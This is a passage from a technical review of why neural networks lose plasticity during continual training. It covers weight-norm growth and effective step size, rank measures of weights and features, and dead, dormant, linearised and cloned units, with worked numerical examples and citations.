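The norm increases at every step unless the gradient is zero. No task requires the larger weights, because the network could compute the same function with smaller ones.

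Growth slows learning because the gradient is inversely proportional to the norm. Suppose that w and its gradient both have length 1, and that the learning rate α is 0.1. One step turns w by about 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. If w is three times as long, the gradient is a third as long, and so is the step. A step of any given length also turns the longer vector about a third as much, so w turns by about 0.64 degrees, a ninth of the original angle. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, therefore defines the effective step size of plain gradient descent as α/‖w‖².

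Growth also slows over time, because gradients shrink as the norm grows and so add less to it. If the gradient changes only because of the norm, w in this example takes about 4,000 steps to triple in length and another 61,000 to double from there. Momentum speeds up the growth. It adds past gradients to each step, and these were perpendicular to the weights at the time but not to the current weights, so they push w outwards. Heo and colleagues calculate that, for updates of the same length, a typical momentum setting of 0.9 eventually makes the squared norm grow 19 times as much as it would without momentum. In one experiment in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), norm growth cut the effective step size tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, prevented most of this decline.

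Adam's rescaling cancels the shrinking of the gradient but not the greater length of the weights, so its effective step size is α/‖w‖. Tripling the norm divides the effective step size by three, rather than by nine as under plain gradient descent. But the norm also grows faster under Adam, because the updates don't get shorter as the weights grow. If Adam's updates are of constant length and roughly perpendicular to the weights, the norm grows as the square root of the number of steps, compared with the fourth root under plain gradient descent. In both cases the effective step size falls as one over the square root of the number of steps. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) reports square-root growth in T5, a language model, although T5 is not fully scale-invariant.

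Adam's steps can also become too large. Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, trained a two-layer network on 40 successive sets of random labels for MNIST, with a penalty on large weights. As the weights grew, the first layer's step size after Adam's rescaling drifted upwards, and accuracy fell to chance. When they lowered the step size automatically, accuracy kept improving from task to task. So the same growth in norm may require a larger step size in one network and a smaller one in another.

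### Fifteen million steps of changing labels

Lyle and colleagues compared networks with and without normalisation in their 2024 study of the causes of plasticity loss. They trained several architectures for 15 million steps to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, repeatedly re-randomising the labels. Larger norms accompanied loss of plasticity in every architecture. In the normalised networks, performance on new labels declined smoothly as the norm grew, as it would if the effective step size were shrinking. In the networks without normalisation, the norm rose rapidly at first and then levelled off because units had saturated.

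Saturated units pass back no gradient, so weight growth that saturates a network's units can stop both learning and further growth. For example, one network's norm might rise to 50 before all its units saturate, while a normalised network's norm might slowly reach 200 as it continues to learn slowly. Growth has damaged both networks, but the first is less trainable despite its smaller norm. Norm growth can therefore cause loss of plasticity even if a larger final norm does not always mean lower trainability.

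Comparisons of weight norms between networks are therefore hard to interpret, and the correlation between norm and trainability can even change sign between settings. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), weight magnitudes on Continual ImageNet differed mainly between the two network architectures, not between the training methods. The saturation argument also makes the norm explanation harder to refute, since a network that has stopped learning could have either a high or a moderate norm. Stronger evidence requires experiments that change the norm directly.

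Rescaling the weights of a normalised network changes their norm but not the function the network computes, so the effect of the norm can be tested separately. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and re-randomised the labels 500 times, each time creating a new task. Without normalisation, the gradients grew to unstable sizes as the norm rose, whereas with layer normalisation they shrank sharply. Performance on later tasks fell in both cases. But when the researchers returned the normalised network's weights to their initial norm after every task, without changing their direction, the network continued to perform like a freshly initialised one.

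In that experiment, trainability was lost because the weights were too long relative to the step size α, while their directions were still good starting points for further training. This problem is milder than ill-conditioning because tripling the length of all the weights slows learning by the same factor in every direction, and a larger α restores the original speed.

A shrinking effective step size can be useful, as people often lower the step size on purpose towards the end of training. In the same work, Lyle and colleagues held the norm constant in Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent that plays Atari games, and the agent often scored worse than when its weights grew freely. Gradually lowering the step size α closed the gap, so norm growth had been acting as an unplanned step-size schedule. On a long sequence of tasks, this kind of schedule can make the steps very small while there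 is still a lot to learn.

Recent work on language models supports the idea that norm matters mainly through the step size. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared training runs with different step sizes and norms but the same ratio of the two, α/‖W‖, at every step. In each of 26 comparisons, on models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the two loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random seed in one of these set-ups shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016.

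Scale invariance can't fully explain the close match, because these models are only partly scale-invariant. When Liu and colleagues made a model more scale-invariant by fixing the trainable multipliers in its normalisation layers, the mismatch rose from about 0.005 to 0.018. They don't establish why. They also trained on a single unchanging objective, so they didn't test whether the ratio matters as much after the task changes.

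Wen and colleagues fixed the norm of each weight matrix throughout training and combined this with Muon, an optimiser that gives each update nearly equal singular values. At 1.2 billion parameters, a standard Adam baseline needed 20–30% more data to match the loss of this method, and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. The method also fixes the length of each update, so constant weight norms may not explain all of the improvement.

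### Uneven growth and saturated attention

A larger α can't fully compensate for norm growth when some layers grow much more than others. Suppose the weight norm of one normalised layer triples while another's grows tenfold. Under plain gradient descent, their effective step sizes fall to a ninth and a hundredth of their original values. Multiplying α by nine restores the first layer's effective step size but brings the second's back to only 9% of its original value. The network has become ill-conditioned, although each layer on its own may be no worse conditioned than before.

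Lyle and colleagues produced uneven weight growth in a small fully connected network by training it on fixed random inputs, with targets that all rose and fell together over time. Changing the relative scales of the input, hidden and output layers led to very different patterns of growth, and networks whose weights had grown unevenly sometimes had difficulty with a new task. The experiment shows that the imbalance and the difficulty occurred together, but not whether one caused the other.

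In another of their experiments, it hardly mattered that weights grew unevenly across layers. They trained pairs of identical normalised networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, letting the weights grow in one network and holding their norms constant in the other. Lowering the second network's step size separately in each layer, to match the growth in the first, reproduces the first network's training exactly. Lowering it by the same amount in every layer came almost as close.

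Growth can do more damage in attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word's representation draws on those of other words. The model scores each pair of words by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The queries and keys come from two weight matrices, so doubling both matrices quadruples the scores.

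If two words have scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling both the query and key matrices changes the scores to 8 and 0, and the weights to 0.9997 and 0.0003. The attention weights are then about 300 times less sensitive to a small change in the scores. Softmax has saturated, and the error signal passing back through it to the queries and keys almost vanishes. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) shows that if the top score exceeds all the others by Δ, the total weight on the other T − 1 words is at most (T − 1)e^(−Δ).

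In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), attention scores grew because the queries and keys became larger, not because they became more closely aligned. At high step sizes, even small models diverged unless their queries and keys were normalised first. Saturation may therefore accompany sudden training failure as well as gradual slowdown.

Attention runs several sets of queries and keys, called heads, in parallel, so normalising a whole layer at once may not limit the norm of each head. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model in which this normalisation controlled only the combined size of the heads. The norms of a few heads grew far beyond the rest, their scores kept rising, and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalising each head separately, with all other settings unchanged, suppressed the outlying norms and the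 growth in scores.

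## Rank and stable rank of weights and features

A matrix that stretches 100 directions equally can have the same norm as one that flattens 99 of them, so a layer can pass on very little information without this showing in its norm. Rank measures show how many directions are not flattened. In many experiments, rank falls as a network loses plasticity, and some researchers suspect that the network becomes hard to train because it has too few directions left to learn in.

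### Five ways to count directions

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. By this count, a singular value of 0.000001 matters as much as one of 10, so researchers usually prefer measures that give less weight to small values. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, σ₂ the next largest, and so on, then:

- Stable rank is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².
- Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The sum in the exponent is the entropy, which is higher when the singular values are more equal. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k.
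- The 99% rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total. Some authors add up the singular values themselves, and others add up their squares.

| Measure | Singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) | Singular values (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 2.2 | 2 |
| 99% rank, plain values | 4 | 2 |
| 99% rank, squares | 3 | 2 |

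For the first matrix, the squared singular values add up to 103, and dividing by 10² gives a stable rank of 1.03. The shares pᵢ are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13. Their entropy is 0.79, and e^0.79 is about 2.2. The three largest singular values make up 92% of the plain total but 99.03% of the squared total, so the 99% rank is 4 using the singular values and 3 using their squares.

Stable rank is higher for the second matrix, but the other four measures are higher for the first. The gaps between the measures widen in larger matrices. If one singular value is 100 and another 511 are 1, the stable rank is 1.05 and the effective rank is about 288, while the 99% rank is 506 when computed from the singular values and 407 when computed from their squares.

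Papers also use the names inconsistently. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "effective rank" for the 99% rank computed from plain values, while Dohare and colleagues use it for the entropy formula. Kumar and colleagues abbreviate their measure to "srank", but Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, use that abbreviation for stable rank. Wang and colleagues call the squared version of the 99% rank "energy rank".

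Chung and colleagues give the formula for stable rank without the square in the denominator, which would make the stable rank of the first matrix 10.3. This must be a misprint, because they also state that stable rank never exceeds exact rank, which here is 4. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, add a threshold rank, the number of singular values above a fixed cutoff. Unlike the other measures, it changes when the whole matrix is rescaled. With a cutoff of 1.5, doubling the first matrix raises its threshold rank from 1 to 4.

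### Weights and features can have different ranks

Computing the rank of a weight matrix requires no data. The rank of a layer's features is the rank of a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, so it depends on the inputs chosen.

In a layer of three ReLU units whose weight matrix is the identity, each unit copies one of three non-negative inputs. On the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the feature matrix has rank 3. If the data change to (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), every row of the feature matrix is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), and its rank drops to 1 although the weights have not changed.

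Weight rank can also fall without feature rank falling. Suppose training makes all three units depend only on the first input, with weight 1 and offsets of 0, −1 and −2. The weight matrix now has rank 1. But for inputs whose first entries are 1, 2 and 3, the features are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which have rank 3 because each unit becomes active at a different input value.

Feature rank also depends on the number of inputs. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues computed singular values from 128 inputs, so the rank they measured could not exceed 128, however wide the layer. Dohare and colleagues used 2,000 inputs.

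Stable rank is a particularly poor guide to ReLU features. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the features of different inputs share a large average, which produces one dominant singular value even in an untrained network. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for a random ReLU layer and n perpendicular inputs, the expected dot product of an input's features with themselves is twice that with any other input's features. In a very wide layer, the stable rank is therefore about 2n/(n + 1). For 100 inputs this is 1.98, although the effective rank is about 88, so a stable rank near 2 does not necessarily mean that training has damaged the features.

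### How low rank could hinder learning

The link between rank and ill-conditioning is exact if only the output layer trains, the features stay fixed, and the loss is half the squared error. The Hessian is then ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the feature matrix, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are the squares of Φ's singular values.

Features with singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) give curvatures of 100 and 1, the same as the stretched bowl that takes gradient descent at least 231 steps. Features with singular values (1, 1, 0, 0) give two curvatures of 1 and two of 0. One step of size 1 then removes all the error in the first two directions, and no number of steps removes the rest. So dominance by one direction makes learning slow, while a missing direction makes some targets unreachable. (The Hessian of the whole network has a rank too, and *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*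 (2025) is among the works that connect loss of plasticity to such second-order information.)

Low feature rank matters most when the new targets are arbitrary. If the features of 1,000 inputs have rank 50, the output layer can on average account for only 5% of the squared size of random targets. Dohare and colleagues argue that this problem compounds over a sequence of tasks because each task starts from the low-rank solution to the previous one, so the network can initially represent fewer and fewer solutions.

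Kumar and colleagues tested part of this argument in a gridworld, a simple simulated grid for which they could compute the correct predictions exactly. They measured how well a linear output layer could reproduce those predictions from the network's features. The error rose steadily as the rank of the features fell. But they held the features fixed in this test, whereas ordinary training can create new features by changing the earlier layers.

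Low-rank features can also restrict how the weights change. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over inputs, and each term is the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input. If the layer's inputs span only r dimensions, the gradient has rank at most r. Ren and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for attention layers and describe a feedback loop in which low-rank activations produce low-rank updates. The loop does not fully constrain the network, because the first layer still receives the original data.

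Falling stable rank can also make training diverge. A matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, equals its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its stable rank. If the stable rank drops from 100 to 4 while the Frobenius norm stays fixed, the spectral norm grows fivefold. When neighbouring layers stretch the same direction, their spectral norms multiply through the network. In a language model with 5 million parameters, Ren and colleagues saw the stable rank of the early layers' weights drop sharply around step 20,000, just before the gradients exploded. Making the singular values equal every 100 steps prevented the failure, but this also reduces the largest singular value, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having few dominant directions.

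### Why rank falls during training

Most tasks need far fewer directions than a network has. In Chung and colleagues' simulated control tasks, the stable rank of the weight matrices in 64-unit layers fell quickly and then settled, often below 10. When they forced the units to stay perpendicular only within each of two groups of 32, it settled at around 32. They suggest that networks tend to reduce stable rank until it is just enough for the task.

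Units that duplicate one another or stop responding reduce the rank of the features, because an exact copy or a unit that always outputs zero adds no new direction. Joudaki and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 40 successive tasks, each with five classes of photographs, and found that effective rank fell as duplicate or frozen units appeared.

Rank can also fall because strong directions grow faster than weak ones. Kumar and colleagues analysed this in networks without activation functions. If three weight matrices in a row produce the features, each singular value σ of their product changes at a speed proportional to σ^(4/3) times the strength of the gradient along its direction. When the gradients are equally strong, a singular value of 1 changes 10,000 times as fast as one of 0.001. The directions that a task strengthens early therefore become much larger than the others,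 so stable rank, effective rank and 99% rank all fall, even if the small singular values never shrink.

Reinforcement learning can reduce rank further through the way it produces targets. An agent's value network predicts the total future reward that will follow an action, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Waiting to observe the whole total is slow, so many agents train on a substitute:

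target = reward + γ × the network's earlier prediction for what follows

Using a network's own predictions as targets in this way is called bootstrapping. Kumar and colleagues studied it in agents that learned Atari games from a fixed record of past play. After an initial period, the 99% rank of the features fell to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512, and performance usually fell with it. In agents that collected new data as they learned, taking more gradient steps between rounds of data collection made the rank fall earlier.

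Repeated bootstrapping can make the singular values more unequal. Suppose each round of bootstrapping carries over 90% of the previous value in one direction and 50% in another, and the reward adds 1 to each. If both values start at 1, they reach 6.9 and 2.0 after ten rounds. Kumar and colleagues prove, for an idealised network, that this kind of imbalance tends to grow from round to round.

In this example the imbalance levels off at 5 to 1, because the reward keeps adding to both directions. Their analysis also explains how rank might fall further. As the predictions approach the correct values, the targets barely change between rounds, so little offsets gradient descent's tendency toward low rank.

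Their control experiments support this account. Rank did not collapse when they trained the network on observed total rewards instead of its own predictions, but it did when they kept bootstrapping and reinitialised the network at the start of every round. The second result complicates the drift hypothesis, because a new network cannot inherit low-rank weights from earlier training, so the collapse must have come through the targets.

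In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) argue that bootstrapping alone is not enough to cause low feature rank. In Atari agents that still bootstrapped, replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final 99% rank by about 67, the largest effect of any single change they tried. They attribute the low rank and poor performance late in training to large numbers of dead ReLU units. If they are right, low rank may be partly a symptom of dead units, which remove directions from the features and block the gradients needed to restore them.

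### Large targets and one dominant direction

Targets with a large average can produce badly conditioned features even without bootstrapping or changing data. In a 2024 experiment, Lyle and colleagues added a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 to random targets between −1 and 1. The larger the constant, the higher the network's loss after later training on new random targets. Having to unlearn the old average can't fully explain this effect, because it also occurred when the new targets included the same constant.

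The singular values of the features suggest why. As the constant rose from 0 to 100 in networks without layer normalisation, the largest singular value rose from roughly 10³ to 10⁸. Under squared error, this increases the steepest curvature for the output layer alone 10-billion-fold. Lyle and colleagues found that the corresponding direction contributed almost the same amount to the network's output for every input, so the network was using this direction to represent the constant.

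The output layer has an adjustable offset that could represent the constant without affecting the features, but that offset did not grow consistently with the constant. This is probably because the network can shift its output much faster through many features than through one offset. Suppose an output unit receives 256 features that average 0.5. Adam, the optimiser used here, initially moves each weight and the offset by about the same amount, so the 256 weights together shift the output about 128 times as much as the offset does.

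Further training on new targets with an average of zero did not remove the dominant direction from the features. The network learned to cancel the direction in its output, where its contribution fell almost to zero, but the largest singular value stayed high. Layer normalisation limited the size of the features and reduced the problem, although the smaller singular values still declined relative to the largest.

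Lyle and colleagues also tested large targets whose average was zero, by scaling up part of the first set of targets without adding a constant. This did not make new targets of ordinary size harder to learn, so the harm came from the large average and not from large targets in general.

Targets in reinforcement learning often have a large average. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the correct predictions are close to 100, while the values of a right and a wrong choice may differ by only 1. This large average can make the agent's features badly conditioned, even when the differences it needs to learn are small.

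### When losing directions does no harm

A falling rank can reflect efficient compression. A network that tells two kinds of object apart needs only one direction in its last layer, and discarding the others may help it ignore irrelevant detail. Kumar and colleagues note that rank also falls in ordinary supervised learning, and that this usually helps generalisation. Dohare and colleagues write that the decline they observed "is not necessarily a problem".

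On this view, low rank hinders the next task only if that task depends on the lost directions. For example, if the features have singular values (10, 1, 1, 1), the output layer can learn targets along the dominant direction in one step with a suitable step size, but takes hundreds of steps to learn targets along a weaker one.

Even a single missing direction, however, can stop a network from learning if the task depends on it. Wang and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which, for example, with 100 inputs, 98 produce perpendicular features of equal size, so the effective rank is 98, close to the maximum. The other two inputs activate no units, and the output weights are all zero. If the task is to output 1 for one of these two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, every gradient is zero and the network never learns. If the targets for these two inputs were 0, the network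 could fit any targets for the other 98 in one well-chosen step.

In reinforcement learning, Gulcehre and colleagues found that the rank of the features often fell to single digits within the first few updates of training, without reducing the agent's performance. Rank then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour, which shows that networks can recover from low rank, at least when the small singular values have not reached exactly zero. Rank fell again later in only some runs, often together with performance.

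They also compared many agents. In a narrow range of settings, agents with higher rank scored better, but the relationship disappeared when they included more models and a wider range of settings. The relationship was strong for ReLU networks on two games they studied closely, but not for tanh networks. Game scores also depend on things other than trainability, so these results are stronger evidence against using rank as a guide to performance than against rank having any effect on learning speed.

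In Dohare and colleagues' experiments on Permuted MNIST, preventing further rank loss was not enough to preserve trainability. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, stopped the decline in effective rank after about 200 tasks, but the network lost more plasticity than under ordinary training. Shrinking the weights and adding noise also stopped the decline in rank, and the network lost almost no plasticity.

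Experiments that lower the rank from the start give mixed results. Chung and colleagues found that a low stable rank at initialisation did not necessarily stop an agent from learning a task. Kastner and colleagues did slow learning, but they made some singular values about 100,000 times smaller than the rest. Kumar and colleagues instead added a penalty to keep the singular values of the features more equal, which improved results on most games when agents learned from fixed data.

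Language models can also train successfully under rank constraints. Shivagunde and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that restrict the rank of the weights or their updates, in models with 60 to 350 million parameters. The restricted models predicted text almost as well as the ordinary ones, but they ended up in different regions of weight space and had different internal activity. The comparison did not include training the finished models on a new task, so it does not show whether the restricted ones would have adapted more slowly.

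Tests that use random targets are likely to exaggerate how much compression reduces trainability. Random targets draw on all directions equally, including those the previous task did not use. Natural tasks often share structure, so the directions that one task strengthens may be the ones the next task requires.

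## Similar, inactive and linear neurons

A layer's rank can fall because its units become similar or because they stop responding. The rank alone doesn't show which has happened, but the individual units do. Examining them also helps explain how a change of task can damage a network and why gradient descent sometimes cannot repair the damage.

### Neuron weight similarity

The incoming weights of each unit form one row of the layer's weight matrix. Neuron weight similarity is the average cosine between these rows, over all pairs of different units:

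similarity = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (|wᵢ| |wⱼ|), summed over all i ≠ j

Here n is the number of units and wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, used the same average for convolutional networks and called it "forward correlation". Orthogonal initialisation sets this average to zero if the layer has no more units than inputs. When Chung and colleagues trained agents on sequences of robot-arm tasks, similarity rose in most of them while stable rank fell.

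The two measures are linked. If every weight vector has length 1, the squared singular values of the matrix add up to n. Adding the n weight vectors together and dividing by √n gives a vector with a squared length of 1 + (n − 1) × similarity, and the largest squared singular value must be at least this big. Therefore

stable rank ≤ n / (1 + (n − 1) × similarity)

The two sides are equal when every pair has the same non-negative cosine. For example, with 64 unit-length vectors and every cosine equal to 0.1, the largest squared singular value is 1 + 63 × 0.1 = 7.3, and the stable rank is 64/7.3, or about 8.8. It would be 64 if the vectors were orthogonal, and here each pair is still 84 degrees apart, so a slight similarity across all pairs can greatly reduce the stable rank. But the other 63 squared singular values are all 0.9, so the effective rank is still about 63 and the condition number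 is only 2.8. This layer isn't necessarily hard to train.

Average similarity can also be near zero, as in a healthy layer, when the weights have completely collapsed. Suppose 32 of the 64 weight vectors point in one direction and the other 32 point the opposite way, so the matrix has rank one. Of the 4,032 ordered pairs, 1,984 have a cosine of 1 and 2,048 have a cosine of −1, so the average is −64/4,032, or about −0.016.

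Averaging the absolute or squared cosines avoids the cancellation, and both give 1 in this example. The average squared cosine also limits the stable rank. If q is this average for n unit-length vectors and B = n / (1 + (n − 1)q), the stable rank lies between √B and B, so it is 1 when q is 1. Chung and colleagues also penalise squared cosines to keep weight vectors at right angles, which affects opposite vectors as much as identical ones. Neither average is zero for random weights, so the right comparison is with a newly initialised network. For example, the average absolute cosine is about 0.1 for 64 random vectors in 64 dimensions.

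All these averages are computed from weights, but units with similar weights can still compute different functions. Two ReLU units with opposite weights respond to different inputs, and units with identical weights but different offsets become active at different points.

### Dead, dormant and linearised units

A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative on every example. The slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so no gradient reaches the unit's incoming weights. Its outgoing weights stop learning too, because their gradients are proportional to the unit's output, which is zero. A tanh unit that always outputs nearly 1 is a milder case. Its incoming weights barely change, but its outgoing weights can still learn, and the unit acts as an extra bias for the next layer.

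Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a looser category. They score each unit by its average activity relative to the rest of its layer:

score of unit i = (average of |hᵢ| over the inputs) / (mean of these averages across the layer)

Here hᵢ is the unit's output. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, which they usually set to 0.1 when deciding which units to reset. They write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but the formula makes them average 1. If the scores of 512 units summed to 1, a threshold of 0.1 would make almost every unit dormant.

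Suppose four units have average outputs of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by the layer's mean of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, so only the last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1. If the first unit's output grows to 40, the mean rises to 11 and the third unit's score drops to 0.08, which makes it dormant even though its output is still 0.9.

A dormant unit may still learn, unlike a dead one. The gradient for its incoming weights depends on the slope of its activation function, its inputs and the error signal from later layers, and none of these has to be small when the unit's output is small. *PRIME* (2026), which studies the control of communication drones, makes this distinction and scores units by activity and gradient together.

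In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the activity in Sokar and colleagues' score with the size of the gradient. They tested the original score on a network that learned to make a simulated dog walk. This network has normalisation layers and residual branches, which carry a signal past some layers and add it back in later. The activity score missed units with very small gradients and flagged many with large ones. Activity is also a poor guide with leaky ReLU. This function multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so a nearly inactive unit still has a nonzero slope.

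As written, the gradient score can miss dead ReLU units. It uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output, which can be large even when the unit is dead, because the ReLU's zero slope blocks the gradient only one step further back. To detect dead units reliably, the score would have to use the gradient that reaches the incoming weights.

Unlike dead units, linearised units let gradients through, but they add little to what the network can compute. A ReLU unit is linearised if its input is positive on every example, since it then copies its input. A smooth activation function is nearly linear if its inputs hardly vary. Lyle and colleagues drew attention to these units in 2024 and also called them "zombie units". Leaky ReLU prevents dead units, but a leaky unit whose inputs are all negative is linearised. If its slope there is 0.01, it passes back only 1% of the gradient.

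If every unit in a network becomes linear, its layers are equivalent to a single matrix. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, such a network with one output and no offsets could match at most 784 arbitrary targets, however many weights it had. Lyle and colleagues prove that learning is similarly limited while the units stay linear. The number of independent ways a small gradient step can change the outputs on the training set is at most the number of input dimensions.

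### How a change of task produces them

Sokar and colleagues traced the spread of inactive units to changing targets. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and counted units with a score of zero. The share of these units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they reshuffled the labels at intervals, with a jump at each reshuffle. Inactive units also accumulated in agents that learned Atari games from a fixed record of play, where the targets changed but the inputs could not. The number of inactive units fell when they gave these agents fixed random targets.

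Most inactive units seem to stay inactive. Sokar and colleagues found that the units dormant at a given point in training overlapped increasingly with those that had been dormant earlier. Some units could still have revived temporarily in between, but deleting dormant units during training did not reduce the agent's score either. Large networks can also develop more dormant units. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the dormant share rose late in training in large networks that kept all their connections, but this rise was largely absent in large networks with most connections removed.

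Sokar and colleagues tested whether dormant units affect later learning by training an agent with many of them to imitate a better agent. The agent with dormant units got worse during training, while a fresh network improved steadily. The two networks differed in many other ways, so dormant units may not be the reason. Lyle and colleagues also found in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity without saturated units.

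Two things happen straight after a change of task that can kill units. The first is a burst of oversized steps from Adam, whose update is

update = α × m / (√v + ε)

m and v are the running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a small constant. A network that has memorised its labels has tiny gradients, so v is tiny when the labels change. Under the usual settings, the newest gradient has a weight of 10% in m, but its square has a weight of only 0.1% in v, so the numerator adjusts to the larger gradients long before the denominator does.

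The formula also shows why Lyle and colleagues' remedy works. A larger ε keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero, and updating v faster shortens the period when the two averages are mismatched. If both averages had the same decay rate, no update could exceed α, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

Second, the gradients themselves push each unit in one direction. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network until it had memorised random labels for MNIST, reshuffled the labels, and continued training from the same weights and optimiser state. The network was now confidently wrong about most images. It reduced its loss fastest by becoming less confident about all of them, and for roughly the first hundred steps its predictions moved towards uncertainty. Lyle and colleagues call this the "erasing" phase.

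A network can become less confident by shrinking its output weights or the features they multiply, and this network mostly shrank the features. For a ReLU unit, that means lowering its pre-activation wherever it is positive. When a layer's inputs are non-negative, as raw pixel values and ReLU outputs are, lowering the pre-activation on some examples tends to lower it on all of them. If the unit's weights change by −α times a sum of non-negative input vectors, its pre-activation for any other non-negative input can only fall or stay the same. In many units, the gradient did push the pre-activations for all inputs down together, while in others it pushed them all up, which turns a ReLU unit into a linearised one.

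Large steps in a direction shared across inputs kill units. Take a ReLU unit with weights (1, 1), no offset, and three inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the loss calls for a lower output on all three equally, the gradient is proportional to their sum, (2, 2). A step of 0.1 times this sum changes the weights to (0.8, 0.8). The unit is still active, so later gradients can raise its weights again. A step 6.5 times as large, which Adam can take after a hundredfold jump in the gradients, changes the weights to (−0.3, −0.3). The unit is then dead, because it outputs zero on all three inputs and receives no gradient. Adam still moves the weights further in the same direction, because it updates them using an average of past gradients. Under the usual settings, these further updates add up to about nine times the last update before the gradient vanished.

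After the erasing phase, the network starts to raise the scores of the correct labels. Different images now require different changes, so a unit's inputs no longer all move together. Some units become nonlinear again if enough of the network can still pass gradients back. A dead unit in a later layer may revive when earlier layers change its inputs. Gradient descent can't revive a dead unit in the first hidden layer unless the data change.

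Clearing Adam's averages when the labels changed roughly halved the number of dead units in a network with one hidden layer, so the mismatch caused about half of the deaths in that experiment. The erasing phase may also explain why gradual changes do less harm. If only 1% of the labels change at a time, most of the network's confident predictions are still correct, so it has little to erase.

### Why clones stay identical

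Joudaki and colleagues developed a theory of traps that shows when units cannot recover. Frozen units, such as dead ReLU units, stay frozen as long as their slope is zero on every input.

The argument for cloned units takes several steps. Divide a network's units into groups, such that units in the same group have the same activation function and no connections to each other. Each input and each output is a group of its own, and an offset counts as a weight from an input that always equals 1. Wherever a group A feeds a group B, assume that:

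- every unit in B receives the same total weight from A;
- every unit in A sends the same total weight to B.

The first condition makes units in the same group give equal outputs. If all the units in A output the same number h, then each unit in B receives h times its total weight from A. The condition makes those totals equal, so the units in B receive the same input and give the same output. Each group at the input has only one member, so the argument can start there and proceed layer by layer.

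The second condition does the same for the error signals, starting from the output. A unit's error signal is its slope times a weighted sum of the error signals in the groups it feeds. If all the units in B have the same error signal e, group B contributes e times the total weight that the unit sends there, which is the same for every unit in A. Their slopes are also equal, because they receive equal inputs. (Joudaki and colleagues swap the two conditions in some of their remarks, but their proof assigns them this way.)

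The gradient for a weight is the output of the unit it comes from times the error signal of the unit it goes to. All the weights from A to B therefore have the same gradient, and a step of gradient descent changes them all by the same amount. After the step, the units in B still receive equal totals and the units in A still send equal totals. The same is true after every later step, whatever the data or the task. Momentum and Adam don't change this, as long as their stored averages are also equal when the units become clones, because weights with equal gradients then get equal updates.

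Clones can have different individual weights. Suppose units a and b are clones, unit c reads only a with weight 1, and unit d reads only b with weight 1. The weight vectors of c and d are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero and this part of the matrix has full rank. Yet a and b always give the same output, so c and d do too. If a step adds 0.1 to each weight, the vectors become (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1), and c and d are still clones. Neuron weight similarity can therefore miss exact duplicates in any layer after the first, while the rank of the features would reveal them.

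If every hidden unit has one clone, the four weights connecting a pair of clones in one hidden layer to a pair in the next always change together. Training can therefore adjust only about a quarter of the weight dimensions between hidden layers.

### What separates clones

Joudaki and colleagues doubled the width of trained networks by cloning every unit, then measured how much of the variation in the units' activity the average of each group of clones could explain. In fully connected networks trained with plain gradient descent, these averages continued to explain 100% of the variation over 500 further passes through CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts. Training with Adam did not separate the clones either, in fully connected networks or in vision transformers.

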